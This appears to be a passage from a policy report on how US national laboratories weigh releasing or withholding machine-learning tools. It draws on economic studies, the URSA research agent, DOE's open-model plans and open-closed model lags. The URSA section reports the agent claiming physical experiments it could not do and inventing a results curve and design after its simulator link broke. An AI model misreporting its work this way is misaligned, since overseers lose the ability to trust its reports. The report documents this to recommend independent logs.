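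In theory, Celera and a drug company should have been able to agree on a price whenever the drug company could make money from a test based on a Celera gene. Williams suggests that negotiations failed partly because Celera didn't know what a test would cost to develop. A company is also in a weak position if it negotiates after it has paid for the research, and one study of chemicals and pharmaceuticals found that companies agreed only 23% of licences beforehand. A lab that licenses a model could avoid some of these problems by publishing standard terms in advance.

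Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case science as a whole lost less than the estimated 20 to 30%. Better data on the same genes wouldn't fix this weakness in the estimate. Williams also doesn't claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, since competition from the company may have sped up sequencing.

### Cheaper access to engineered mice

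The third natural experiment opened access instead of closing it. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering research mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year, and DuPont claimed rights over their later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements didn't apply to mice made by other methods, such as the more common "knock-out" technique.

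In *Of Mice and Academics*, an early draft of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) linked 2,171 types of mouse to the papers that first described them. Scientists usually cite the original paper when they use a mouse, so citations roughly track use. After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose by 30% compared with citations to papers on the other mice. The increase was 22% in the first three years of the main comparison period and 43% after that.

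Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not previously cited a given mouse rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. The newcomers also took the research in new directions. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the published version, explains that papers on these mice began to use keywords nobody had previously connected with them. A group that already has a mouse tends to keep doing similar work, and a new group won't pay a large fee to try an idea that may fail.

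The type of research that increased depended on which restriction DuPont had dropped. Researchers had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all, and easier access led mainly to more basic research. They could already get Onco mice but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications. When DuPont dropped that requirement, the growth was mainly in applied research.

Only 130 of the 2,171 mice came under the agreements, and 28 of those were Cre-lox, so a few popular mice could have influenced the result. The agreements also both relaxed the legal terms and ensured that the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier, would distribute the mice. Murray and colleagues can't separate the two effects. A lab that released a machine-learning model under an open licence without maintaining or documenting it might therefore see a smaller increase in use.

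The published study found no sign that people stop making things they have to give away, a common objection to openness. Researchers did not create fewer new Cre-lox or Onco mice after the agreements. But they were mostly academics, who had reasons to make a mouse other than selling it.

### A restriction that seemed to do little harm

Restrictions do not always slow research as they did in these three studies. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, returned to the human genome and concluded that gene patents had on average made no important difference to follow-on work. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. The patented genes had already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, which would distort a simple comparison, so Sampat and Williams dealt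 with this problem in two ways.

Heidi Williams worked on both this study and the Celera study, and both are about human genes, so the difference in results is probably due to the restrictions. An inventor has to disclose an invention to get a patent, so anyone can read about a patented gene. Celera also let people see its data, but it controlled the database and attached contract terms to its use. The table compares the four cases.

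| Restriction | What outsiders could get | Main limit on them | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime secrecy order (Gross) | Usually nothing, though contractors could ask to share | No disclosure, no patent | Fewer later citations for non-contractors; no detectable loss for contractors |
| Celera's contract terms (Williams) | A view of the data, with free academic use | No redistribution; commercial users needed a licence | 20 to 30% less follow-on work |
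| DuPont's mouse licences (Murray and colleagues) | The papers, and some of the mice | Costly licences, annual reports, claims on later discoveries | Citations rose 30% after DuPont eased the terms |
| Gene patents (Sampat and Williams) | The published patent | The owner could object to some uses | No important effect on average |

Sampat and Williams's comparison would miss the harm if a pending application deterred researchers from studying a gene whether or not the patent was eventually granted, because both groups would be affected equally. Still, the result suggests that a lab with a commercial partner to satisfy should prefer to publish the work and reserve some commercial rights rather than make every user sign a contract to get the data. Reserving commercial rights doesn't help with a security restriction, because a foreign weapons programme will ignore the patent.

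### What open-source software is worth

The evidence on software is less direct. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that widely used open-source software is worth $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side (abstract quoted in Willison, 2025). The second figure is about 2,100 times the first.

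The first figure is the cost of writing all the programs again once. The second is what companies would spend if each had to buy or develop its own replacement, as the Open Logistics Foundation, an industry group, explains. If a program costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it, rewriting it once costs $1 million, but rewriting it at every company costs $2 billion. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the gap between the two figures mostly reflects how many companies use the same code.

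The larger figure probably overstates what companies would lose. If the free program didn't exist, one company could write it and sell copies to the other 1,999 for far less than $1 million each, and some companies would manage without it. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou calculated a replacement cost and did not observe what happened when a program became open or closed, so their study isn't a natural experiment.

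The total is also uncertain. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), a summary of the paper, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. More than $5 trillion of the central estimate comes from programs in one language, Go, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. Python, the usual language for machine learning, accounts for only $55 million of the supply-side figure, which is the cost of rewriting everything once, so that figure mostly reflects other kinds of software.

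The most important result for a lab may be how concentrated the value is. About 5% of the programmers account for 93% of the supply-side value and 96% of the demand-side value. If lab software follows a similar pattern, hardly any release would have a benefit close to the average. This concentration also means that losing a few key developers could do more damage than changing the licence, as Livermore found with DYNA3D.

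### When a lab should sell exclusive rights

A lab could also keep a tool closed to license it. The National Academies' *Advancing Commercialization of Digital Products from Federal Laboratories* (2021) considers when this serves the public. Federal labs don't need royalties to pay for their operations, though a small share of labs use royalties to fund their licensing offices. Charging for a product therefore usually just reduces how many people use it.

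The National Academies recommend making a product publicly available if companies can use it as it is, like most scientific data, or after modest changes, like many research tools. An exclusive licence makes sense only when the product is expensive to turn into something useful and no company would pay for that work if its competitors could sell the same thing. Health software that needs regulatory approval is one example. Unless both conditions hold, an exclusive licence only transfers wealth from the public to one company.

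There is some evidence that exclusivity is occasionally necessary. Studies of university inventions suggest that companies may need exclusive licences before they will invest in early-stage work, and officials have given Congress and its auditors examples from federal agencies, including a program to help cotton farmers decide when to irrigate. But the National Academies acknowledge that nobody knows how common such cases are, and that it is hard to predict what adapting a technology will cost and whether a company would do it without exclusive rights.

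By these criteria, most lab machine learning tools should be open unless security or a partner's rights prevent it. Engineers could use the metal surrogate for car-safety research with little adaptation. A medical model that needs years of clinical trials might justify an exclusive licence for that use, but the lab could still publish the training method. In its guidance on genomic inventions, the NIH similarly advises against exclusive rights in "broad enabling technologies", a category close to this report's tools that are foundational for the field.

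The National Academies also consider foreign users, who benefit from an open release without having paid for it and may use it to compete with American companies. This objection is economic, so it could apply even to a surrogate model for battery design that no foreign military would want.

### Applying the estimates to a lab's machine learning tools

The studies are most useful for estimating c, the yearly loss from withholding in the decision rule. Suppose that openly releasing the metal surrogate would lead outsiders to publish 50 papers based on it over five years. If the effect is similar to the one found for genes, terms like Celera's would prevent 10 to 15 of those papers. Keeping the model entirely inside the lab would prevent more, since Celera let academics use its data. The loss could approach all 50 if outsiders had no good substitute.

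The cases probably differ most in the availability of substitutes. A scientist studying a particular disease gene can't switch to another gene, but an engineer who can't get one surrogate may be able to use a slower simulation or train a different model. Withholding an ordinary tool with three open competitors might do almost no harm, but the gene estimates may understate the harm of withholding simulation data that only a weapons lab can produce.

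Williams's results support the rule's simplifying assumption that every year of withholding is equally harmful. Each extra year of Celera's control seems to have set research back by about a year. If research had caught up quickly after a delayed release, a long delay would have done little more harm than a short one. The mouse study suggests that the yearly harm may even grow, because the benefits of openness kept increasing for years as new groups started using the mice.

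A lab can easily underestimate c because it will naturally ask its current collaborators who would use a tool. In the mouse study, most of the growth came from scientists who hadn't used the mice before.

Some of the costs of secrecy probably don't apply to national laboratories. Gross's small firms left a field because secrecy took away their chance to profit, whereas a lab's contractor earns a fee from the government whether or not the work is secret. Researchers may still leave if they can't publish, but none of these studies measured that. The estimates also leave out benefits like the fixes and contributions Sandia got from releasing LAMMPS, because patents, genes and mice don't improve when people report faults in them, the way software does.

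The studies measure almost none of g, the security gain from withholding. All the studies of follow-on work count any new user as a benefit, so if a foreign weapons programme adopted a lab's model and published a paper citing it, that paper would raise the measured value of openness. Gross's word counts come closest to measuring what secrecy protects, but they don't show whether Germany or Japan could have used the inventions or already had equivalents.

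## What national labs now release and keep back in machine learning

Economic studies can help a lab estimate the cost of withholding a capability, but the lab still has to decide which layers of a project to withhold. In 2026, labs are releasing some layers and restricting others. Los Alamos gives away the program that runs its AI research assistant and offers the larger system around it for licensing. DOE is helping a company train a model that anyone will be able to download, while the weapons labs use models for sensitive questions on machines that outsiders can't access. Most of the evidence comes from the labs' own announcements, which report what a lab chose but seldom who used a tool or what resulted, so they can't show that the lab chose well.

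### The research assistant that Los Alamos gives away

URSA, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, is a program that lets a language model carry out scientific tasks. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of agents. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and a limited job, plus ordinary code that controls what happens next.

The planning agent calls the language model once to draft a plan and again to review the draft for gaps and unrealistic steps. The second call either approves the draft or sends it back. A third call turns the approved plan into a list of steps, each with expected outputs and a test of success. The execution agent then writes code for each step, runs it, reads any error messages and tries again. Another agent develops hypotheses through a staged debate, in which a critic looks for flaws and a "competitor"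 works out how a rival would beat the idea.

The most demanding test was to design a five-layer capsule of fusion fuel for the lasers at the National Ignition Facility. A simulation code called Helios predicted how many neutrons each design would produce. The researchers gave URSA a published paper on a related design and a target of more than 10^17 neutrons. Helios predicted no neutrons from URSA's first design, but URSA found a design close to the best possible within ten runs.

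For comparison, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next design. They started it four times from ten random designs, and the quickest attempt needed 47 runs to match URSA's result. The comparison is small, because URSA attempted the problem only three times. URSA also started with a relevant paper and whatever its language model had learned about fusion, which Bayesian optimisation lacked. That advantage would presumably shrink on a secret problem with no public literature, unless the lab supplied its own documents.

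An easier test is more relevant to the metal surrogate. Given 484 Helios runs and a short instruction, URSA prepared the data, trained two surrogate models and compared their accuracy. If this works generally, someone who has the simulation runs would no longer need a specialist to turn them into a surrogate. The runs would then be the layer most worth protecting, and withholding the training code would achieve less.

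URSA's checks on its own results are weaker than its planning. When the researchers asked it to find new alloys, it planned to make and test metal samples, then reported that it had done so, even after they told it repeatedly that it couldn't do physical experiments. In another case, the execution agent noticed that its connection to Helios was broken, then wrote a summary with a plausible curve and an invented best design. The reviewing agents are also language models, so they can miss the same errors. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend keeping logs that don't depend on the language model, so that a person can check which steps really happened. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026), published ten months after the paper, still lists better handling of such errors as future work.

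Los Alamos National Laboratory's URSA asks a language model whether each system command is safe before running it. But the published instructions tell the model to assume that running Python or Julia code is safe, and URSA writes much of that code itself. The documentation warns that URSA could damage a computer or send out the user's data, and recommends isolating the program.

URSA is released under BSD-3, a standard licence with few conditions. A company may build URSA into a closed product, which the licence for Sandia's LAMMPS would prevent. The public repository dates from August 2025, according to a copy of its record, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *URSA* (2025). By April 2026, 42 people had bookmarked it and 26 had made their own copies to work on. These numbers are modest, but people can install the program without bookmarking or copying the repository.

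### The system that Los Alamos offers for licence

URSA is part of a larger project called ArtIMis, short for Artificial Intelligence for Mission. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *ArtIMis* describes two other main parts, a set of scientific foundation models and a framework for testing them. The public URSA package is 1.7 megabytes, too small to contain a large trained model.

| Layer | Public URSA package | ArtIMis inside the lab |
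|---|---|---|
| Agents and the code that connects them | Included, with permission to change and resell it | URSA, connected to the lab's other AI tools |
| Language model | The user supplies one | Models from industry |
| Scientific foundation models | None of any size | Models trained on large lab datasets |
| Testing | The user checks the results | Purpose-built measures and a graded report card for each model |

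The foundation models learn how a physical system changes from one moment to the next. They are similar to the metal surrogate but more general, and the processes they model include fracture in materials.

The testing framework exists because the usual measures of error suit such models badly. If a model predicts a crack with exactly the right shape but places it slightly too far to the left, a point-by-point comparison scores this as a bad prediction. ArtIMis separately measures how well the prediction matches as it stands, how far it would have to move to match best, and how good that best match is. These measures would help outsiders judge any model of this kind, and publishing them wouldn't give anyone the lab's models or data, so they look like a good candidate for the lab's next release.

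Los Alamos National Laboratory has at least one commercial reason for holding ArtIMis back. Its technology transfer office's listing for ArtIMis gives the patent status as pending and refers enquiries to the licensing staff. An accompanying flyer is headed "Technology Licensing Opportunity". The system is also unfinished. The listing puts it at technology readiness level 5, which means the lab has tested prototype components under working conditions. Security may be another reason, since the models were trained on lab data, but neither document mentions it.

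A US patent application normally becomes public 18 months after filing, so outsiders should then be able to read about the method even if the lab never releases the weights. Los Alamos also doesn't treat all of its models alike. The ArtIMis project page links separately to MORPH, a foundation model for the equations that govern heat, fluids and similar systems, so the URSA package doesn't contain everything the lab shares.

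The lab's own staff have had to work to combine the parts. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos scientists team up to advance the Lab’s AI mission* (2026) describes a day when about 30 of the project's nearly 100 members met to connect the foundation models to URSA. The head of testing wanted to be able to run every team's model by the end of the day, but Earl Lawrence, who directed the event, wasn't sure they had managed it. Outsiders would presumably need longer to connect them. Lawrence said the same process would make the models available to another lab or across DOE, which suggests other labs may get them before the public does.

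### DOE's plan for an open science model

DOE has promised to publish model weights as part of the Genesis Mission. Arcee AI, a small San Francisco company, announced in July 2026 that it was developing Genesis-Science-1 with the department. DOE opened a wider Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August and invited universities, companies and labs to contribute.

Genesis-Science-1 is meant to do the kind of work URSA attempts, such as repairing old simulation code, managing long series of runs and deciding which results to trust. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) puts it in the trillion-parameter class. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and at one byte each, a trillion of them fill about 1,000 gigabytes, so most individuals won't be able to run the model even if they can download it.

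The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives four reasons labs want open weights. A lab may need to run a model on its own machines, keep one version unchanged for years, adapt it to a specialised field, and avoid depending permanently on a company's online service. These are good reasons for a lab to have the weights, but none of them requires public release. A private licence that gave each lab a copy would meet all four needs.

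The case for publishing has to rest on other aims, some of which DOE names. It wants to support open science and reproducibility, make advanced AI easier to obtain, and increase the supply of American open models. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, has said that the United States "kind of dropped the ball on open source" while Chinese developers moved ahead (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). McQuade has a commercial interest in this view, but DOE shares his concern about supply.

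#### Who contributes what

According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computing power, prepares the data, and trains and releases the model, while DOE's labs provide scientific material, define realistic tasks and judge the results. The labs' material can include experimental data, simulation outputs, research software and logs of supercomputer runs.

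Arcee especially wants records that researchers rarely publish, such as partial runs, compiler errors and failed attempts. These records are the closest thing a lab has to a written account of its know-how. A model trained on them could give outsiders some of the judgement that people used to gain only by working beside an experienced scientist. This would help a university group, and it could also help a foreign weapons programme that has its own old simulation codes.

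The Department of Energy (2026) lists five gates that an outside contribution must pass: scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. DOE runs the process with advice from universities, labs and industry. Applicants first send only a description of their material and the terms on which others may use it. Lab material must also complete DOE's release review before it enters the programme.

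All of these checks apply to what goes into the model. A log of one failed simulation may be harmless, but a model trained on thousands of such logs could be good at something no reviewer considered. This is a new form of the composition problem. DOE's sample agreements call for misuse testing before the release of some dangerous kinds of model, but neither DOE nor Arcee has announced such a test for Genesis-Science-1.

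The developers also plan a "governed execution system" to control what the model does. It will run approved tools in isolated environments and record every command, code change and dataset. People will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. A complete record would make invented results like URSA's much easier to catch. But the controls are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the controls. DOE acknowledges that each institution will have to enforce its own controls.

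#### What has appeared so far

| Layer | Promise for Genesis-Science-1 |
|---|---|
| Paper | A technical report |
| Weights | Public release in 2026, under a licence that DOE and Arcee haven't named |
| Source code | Public "workbench and demonstration artifacts", with no commitment to publish the training code |
| Training data | No commitment to publish; contributors keep ownership and set terms of use |
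| Know-how | Selected contributors work with the developers and get early access for evaluation |

The model doesn't seem to have been released by mid-September 2026. The Department of Energy's main Genesis Mission page, last updated on 18 September, listed the initiative's launch but no finished model. DOE and Arcee don't seem to have published a licence or data disclosures by then either.

The schedule was ambitious. The first contributors had until 28 August to deliver their material, which left about four months to use it and still publish that year. Arcee is also attempting a much larger project than before. Its biggest released model has 400 billion parameters, and the company spent about $20 million on its entire 2025 range, as Dina reports. A delay of some months wouldn't be surprising or mean that DOE had changed its mind about openness.

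If the release matches the promise, it will be close to Class III in the Model Openness Framework, and outsiders won't be able to reproduce the model. DOE asks more of other organisations that donate models to the initiative, because it wants those models to have "transparent provenance". Arcee itself argues that a model's licence and training history matter to institutions that do sensitive work.

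DOE may have trouble publishing the data even if it wants to. Security should be a small obstacle if the release review has already cleared the lab material for the public. The contributors' terms could be a larger obstacle, because each contributor decides how others may use its material. Those terms will also be hard to enforce once the weights are public. For example, a university that allowed only non-commercial use of its data could do little about a company that profits from a model trained on that data.

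Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported in May 2026 that another American company besides Arcee, Reflection AI, would provide DOE with open models for the labs to customise. Reflection can use DOE's computers, whereas Arcee has to find its own. When it made the agreement, Reflection hadn't published an advanced open-weight model. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model", but URSA's fusion designs came from closed OpenAI models. His point about reproducibility is stronger, because nobody will be able to repeat the URSA experiment exactly if OpenAI retires those models.

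### Earlier language models from the labs

Oak Ridge released FORGE, a family of open-weight language models for scientific research, in 2023, although the announcement on DOE's portal describes Genesis-Science-1 as the department's first such model. Oak Ridge trained FORGE on its Frontier supercomputer, using text from more than 200 million scientific articles. The largest FORGE model had 26 billion parameters, and Genesis-Science-1 should be nearly 40 times as large.

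In 2023 Argonne was working with Intel towards science models of up to a trillion parameters, to be trained on its new Aurora supercomputer. The project became known as AuroraGPT. Argonne doesn't seem to have released a finished AuroraGPT of the planned size, but its researchers have published methods for testing whether a language model is a competent research assistant. These methods may still be useful, since Argonne now hosts the portal for contributing to the Genesis models.

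Oak Ridge trained FORGE itself and could decide what to do with every layer. A company trains Genesis-Science-1, so the company will have most of the know-how needed to repeat the training. DOE gets a much larger model than its labs have published before, but it has less control over what is disclosed about how the model was made.

### Why labs that publish tools also run models in private

The same labs use AI on work they can't publish. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's strongest models, was running on the lab's Venado supercomputer. Venado spent its first year on subjects such as materials and disease treatment, then moved to a classified network, where all three weapons labs share it. Planned uses include research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration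 with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms the arrangement.

Sandia built a private system, SandiaAI Chat, for more ordinary work such as drafting emails and completing performance reviews. It introduced the system in May 2024 so that staff could ask questions involving sensitive but unclassified information. According to R&D World, the system uses the technology behind ChatGPT but runs in a part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that Sandia controls, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI sees the questions. The system doesn't learn from them. Sandia's staff review any question the system flags as possible abuse, and by early 2025 they had found only false alarms, according to AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform*. By October 2025, the system had received nearly four million questions from more than 15,200 people, or roughly 260 each, according to Sandia Lab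 News (2025).

A lab needs to keep its questions to a model private because the questions themselves can reveal sensitive information. An engineer who asks a public chatbot why a certain alloy cracks at a certain pressure has told the company that runs it what the lab is working on, even if the answer is in a textbook. Thousands of such questions could reveal a good deal about a weapons programme. The lab therefore runs the model inside its own network, where the data is kept, and sends nothing out.

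A lab can copy a model with open weights onto an isolated network without asking anyone's permission or telling the developer what it is for, and then train it further on its own data. Los Alamos already uses some open models in its research. Its ArtIMis project used Nemotron, a language model whose weights Nvidia publishes, to look for molecules that carry radioactive atoms to tumours. Having its own copy also protects a lab from sudden changes. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 in response to the Commerce Department's letter, users who depended on them had no copy to keep using.

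But a lab can also run a closed model privately if its developer agrees. OpenAI agreed to put o3 on a classified machine, though it doesn't publish the model's weights. A famous weapons lab with a large supercomputer can negotiate such a deal more easily than a small university can, so the weapons labs may need open weights less than many other institutions do. The best closed models have also outperformed the best open ones, so a lab with access to both has a reason to keep using the closed ones.

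National labs take much more from open-source machine learning than they give back. If Los Alamos downloads an open model and trains it on plutonium data, it can't publish the result, even though the original was public. A lab can therefore sincerely support open models and still release very little of what it does with them. It can share the general parts, such as fixes to shared software or advice on training.

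In a joint machine learning project, the three weapons labs use open-source training software but share model weights only with each other and keep their data to themselves. They want a shared model that learns from all their data, but each has data it can't simply hand to the others. They therefore use federated learning, in which each lab trains the model on its own data and passes on only the updated weights. Sandia National Laboratories reports a working prototype. The labs first needed a formal agreement on how to transfer weights, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). This caution makes sense because weights can carry traces of the data behind them. The training software is Torchtitan, an open-source library, and the labs have openly discussed how well it runs on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer.

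### Public institutions in Switzerland and China

Switzerland's public institutions have released more than DOE has promised to. In September 2025 the two federal technology institutes, in Lausanne and Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights under a permissive licence, along with the training code, snapshots from partway through training and the means to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can therefore study how training shaped the model, which they won't be able to do with Genesis-Science-1 under present plans.

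The Swiss developers had an easier decision than DOE. They trained Apertus on public text and have no weapons mission, so full disclosure exposed nothing secret. DOE expects much of its model's value to come from material that only its labs have. Apertus is good evidence that a public institution can release every part of a large language model, but it is a weak precedent for releasing simulation data.

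China's public institutions have made different choices. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, released the weights of its science model Intern-S1 in July 2025. The model has 241 billion parameters, and about half of the text in its main round of further training was scientific. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched its model, ScienceOne Omni, in the same month and a second version a year later. Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026) describes 8 million worked examples of scientific reasoning, covering more than 200 kinds of task, and a platform on which researchers can build their own specialised models and agents. It doesn't mention downloadable weights or a licence. A platform can give scientists broad access while the academy keeps control of the model, as a hosted service would for an American lab.

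A country's politics and type of institution don't predict these decisions very well. The Shanghai laboratory has published the weights of Intern-S1, a large science model. DOE has promised to do the same but had listed no finished model by mid-September 2026. DOE can't keep a general science assistant from Chinese researchers by withholding its own, because they already have Intern-S1, but it could still protect the lab records that would make an American model better.

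## How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

A withheld capability stays exclusive only until someone else builds, steals or buys an equivalent. This period, T in the decision rule, is easier to observe than the rule's other quantities because several groups measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Nearly all the measurements concern commercial language models, so they apply much better to some of a national lab's work than to the rest.

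### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Its comparison uses an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit the known scores. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on easier ones. The index can therefore compare two models even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmarks.

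To calculate the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open model available on each day and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results, which is a generous standard. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Each score is uncertain by several points, so whether Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro depends on the standard.

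Government evaluators get somewhat different numbers. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best models of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

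Epoch AI has also measured individual skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports the lag on a cyber version of the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see.

| Measurement | Lag in months |
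|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks combined | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, long network attack | Nearly 7 for the better open model |
| Barry, GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
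| *How far behind are open models?*, 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The split between public and private benchmarks is probably the most useful part of this table. Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, which would make the lags on those tests look somewhat shorter than they are. A lab that wants to know how close other developers are to matching one of its tools should test their models on unpublished problems.

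The evaluators don't agree on the trend either. AISI found that the cyber lag, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had since shrunk. Epoch AI's overall lag grew slightly, from three months to four. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's results show the gap widening. Still, every figure in the table is under a year, and catching up this far doesn't require enormous resources. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI.

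In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks on them without human help, and deliberately gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, the researchers concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived, citing Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it said the two models had the same kind of ability, not that they were equally good.

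In July, UK AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3 to be well below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But AISI found that Kimi K3's successor, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department restricted in June. Five months later, anyone could download a comparable model, at least for this kind of attack.

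For a national lab, these lags could overestimate how long a capability stays exclusive if the rival is a capable state or company that keeps its own models closed, because that rival may catch up well before any open model does. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models came from several companies and were within about four months of each other at the usual rate of progress. The lags could also be an underestimate for a capability that nobody outside the lab knows about. These studies measure the lag from the day a company releases a closed model. From then on, competitors can see what the model does and train on its answers, which they can't do with a model that never leaves a classified network.

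### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known early attempt to gain time by withholding a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about it and the weights of the smallest version, which had about 124 million parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to generate fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and promised to review it.

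OpenAI then staged the release, widening access in steps while watching for harm. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model in November. Two days after the August release, the two Brown University students published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they said took about $50,000 of cloud computing. The public therefore had an equivalent in a little over six months, close to the lags in the table above. Capable groups had one sooner. OpenAI said that August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them chose not to publish, which accounts for part of the delay.

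When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners had found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. They had also found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and that software could detect its output about 95% of the time, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI concluded that staged release was worth repeating.

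The absence of misuse of GPT-2 is weak support for withholding it, because the model may never have been very dangerous. The stronger argument for the delay is that it gave researchers nine months to study how to detect generated text and how persuasive it is before the full model was out. GPT-2 was also easy to replicate, because OpenAI had published the method and the training data came from the public web. A replicator needed only money and some skill. A lab that publishes its paper but withholds the weights of a model trained on public data should expect the capability to stay exclusive for a similarly short time.

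OpenAI became less open after this. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through a hosted service, which let it cut off abusers and charge for access. It left GPT-4's size, data and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 OpenAI again released an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b. That model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, below the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, which came out two days later.

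### Why companies publish less

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made it much harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described stricter review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

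They cited competition, since rivals had turned Google's published ideas into products. Critics among the staff said the review also held up results that made Google's Gemini models look bad, and that being unable to publish hurts researchers' careers and may lead them to leave. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and wants to keep contributing to the field. Its releases since then follow a similar division. In April 2026 it released the weights for Gemma 4, a fairly small model, but it offers its Gemini models to outsiders only as a service.

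A six-month embargo lasts about as long as open models take to catch up, so an idea may have lost most of its competitive value by the time the paper appears. A national lab could adopt the same arrangement for methods it expects to become less sensitive, and its researchers would at least know when they could publish.

Meta changed course more openly. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that giving away the Llama models did the company little harm, partly because Meta didn't sell access to models and partly because competitors were so close that one released model gave nobody a large advantage. He also argued that closing models would not keep them from hostile states, which are good at espionage and could steal a model on a thumb drive. A year later he wrote that AI that surpasses humans would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it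 made open source. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's service.

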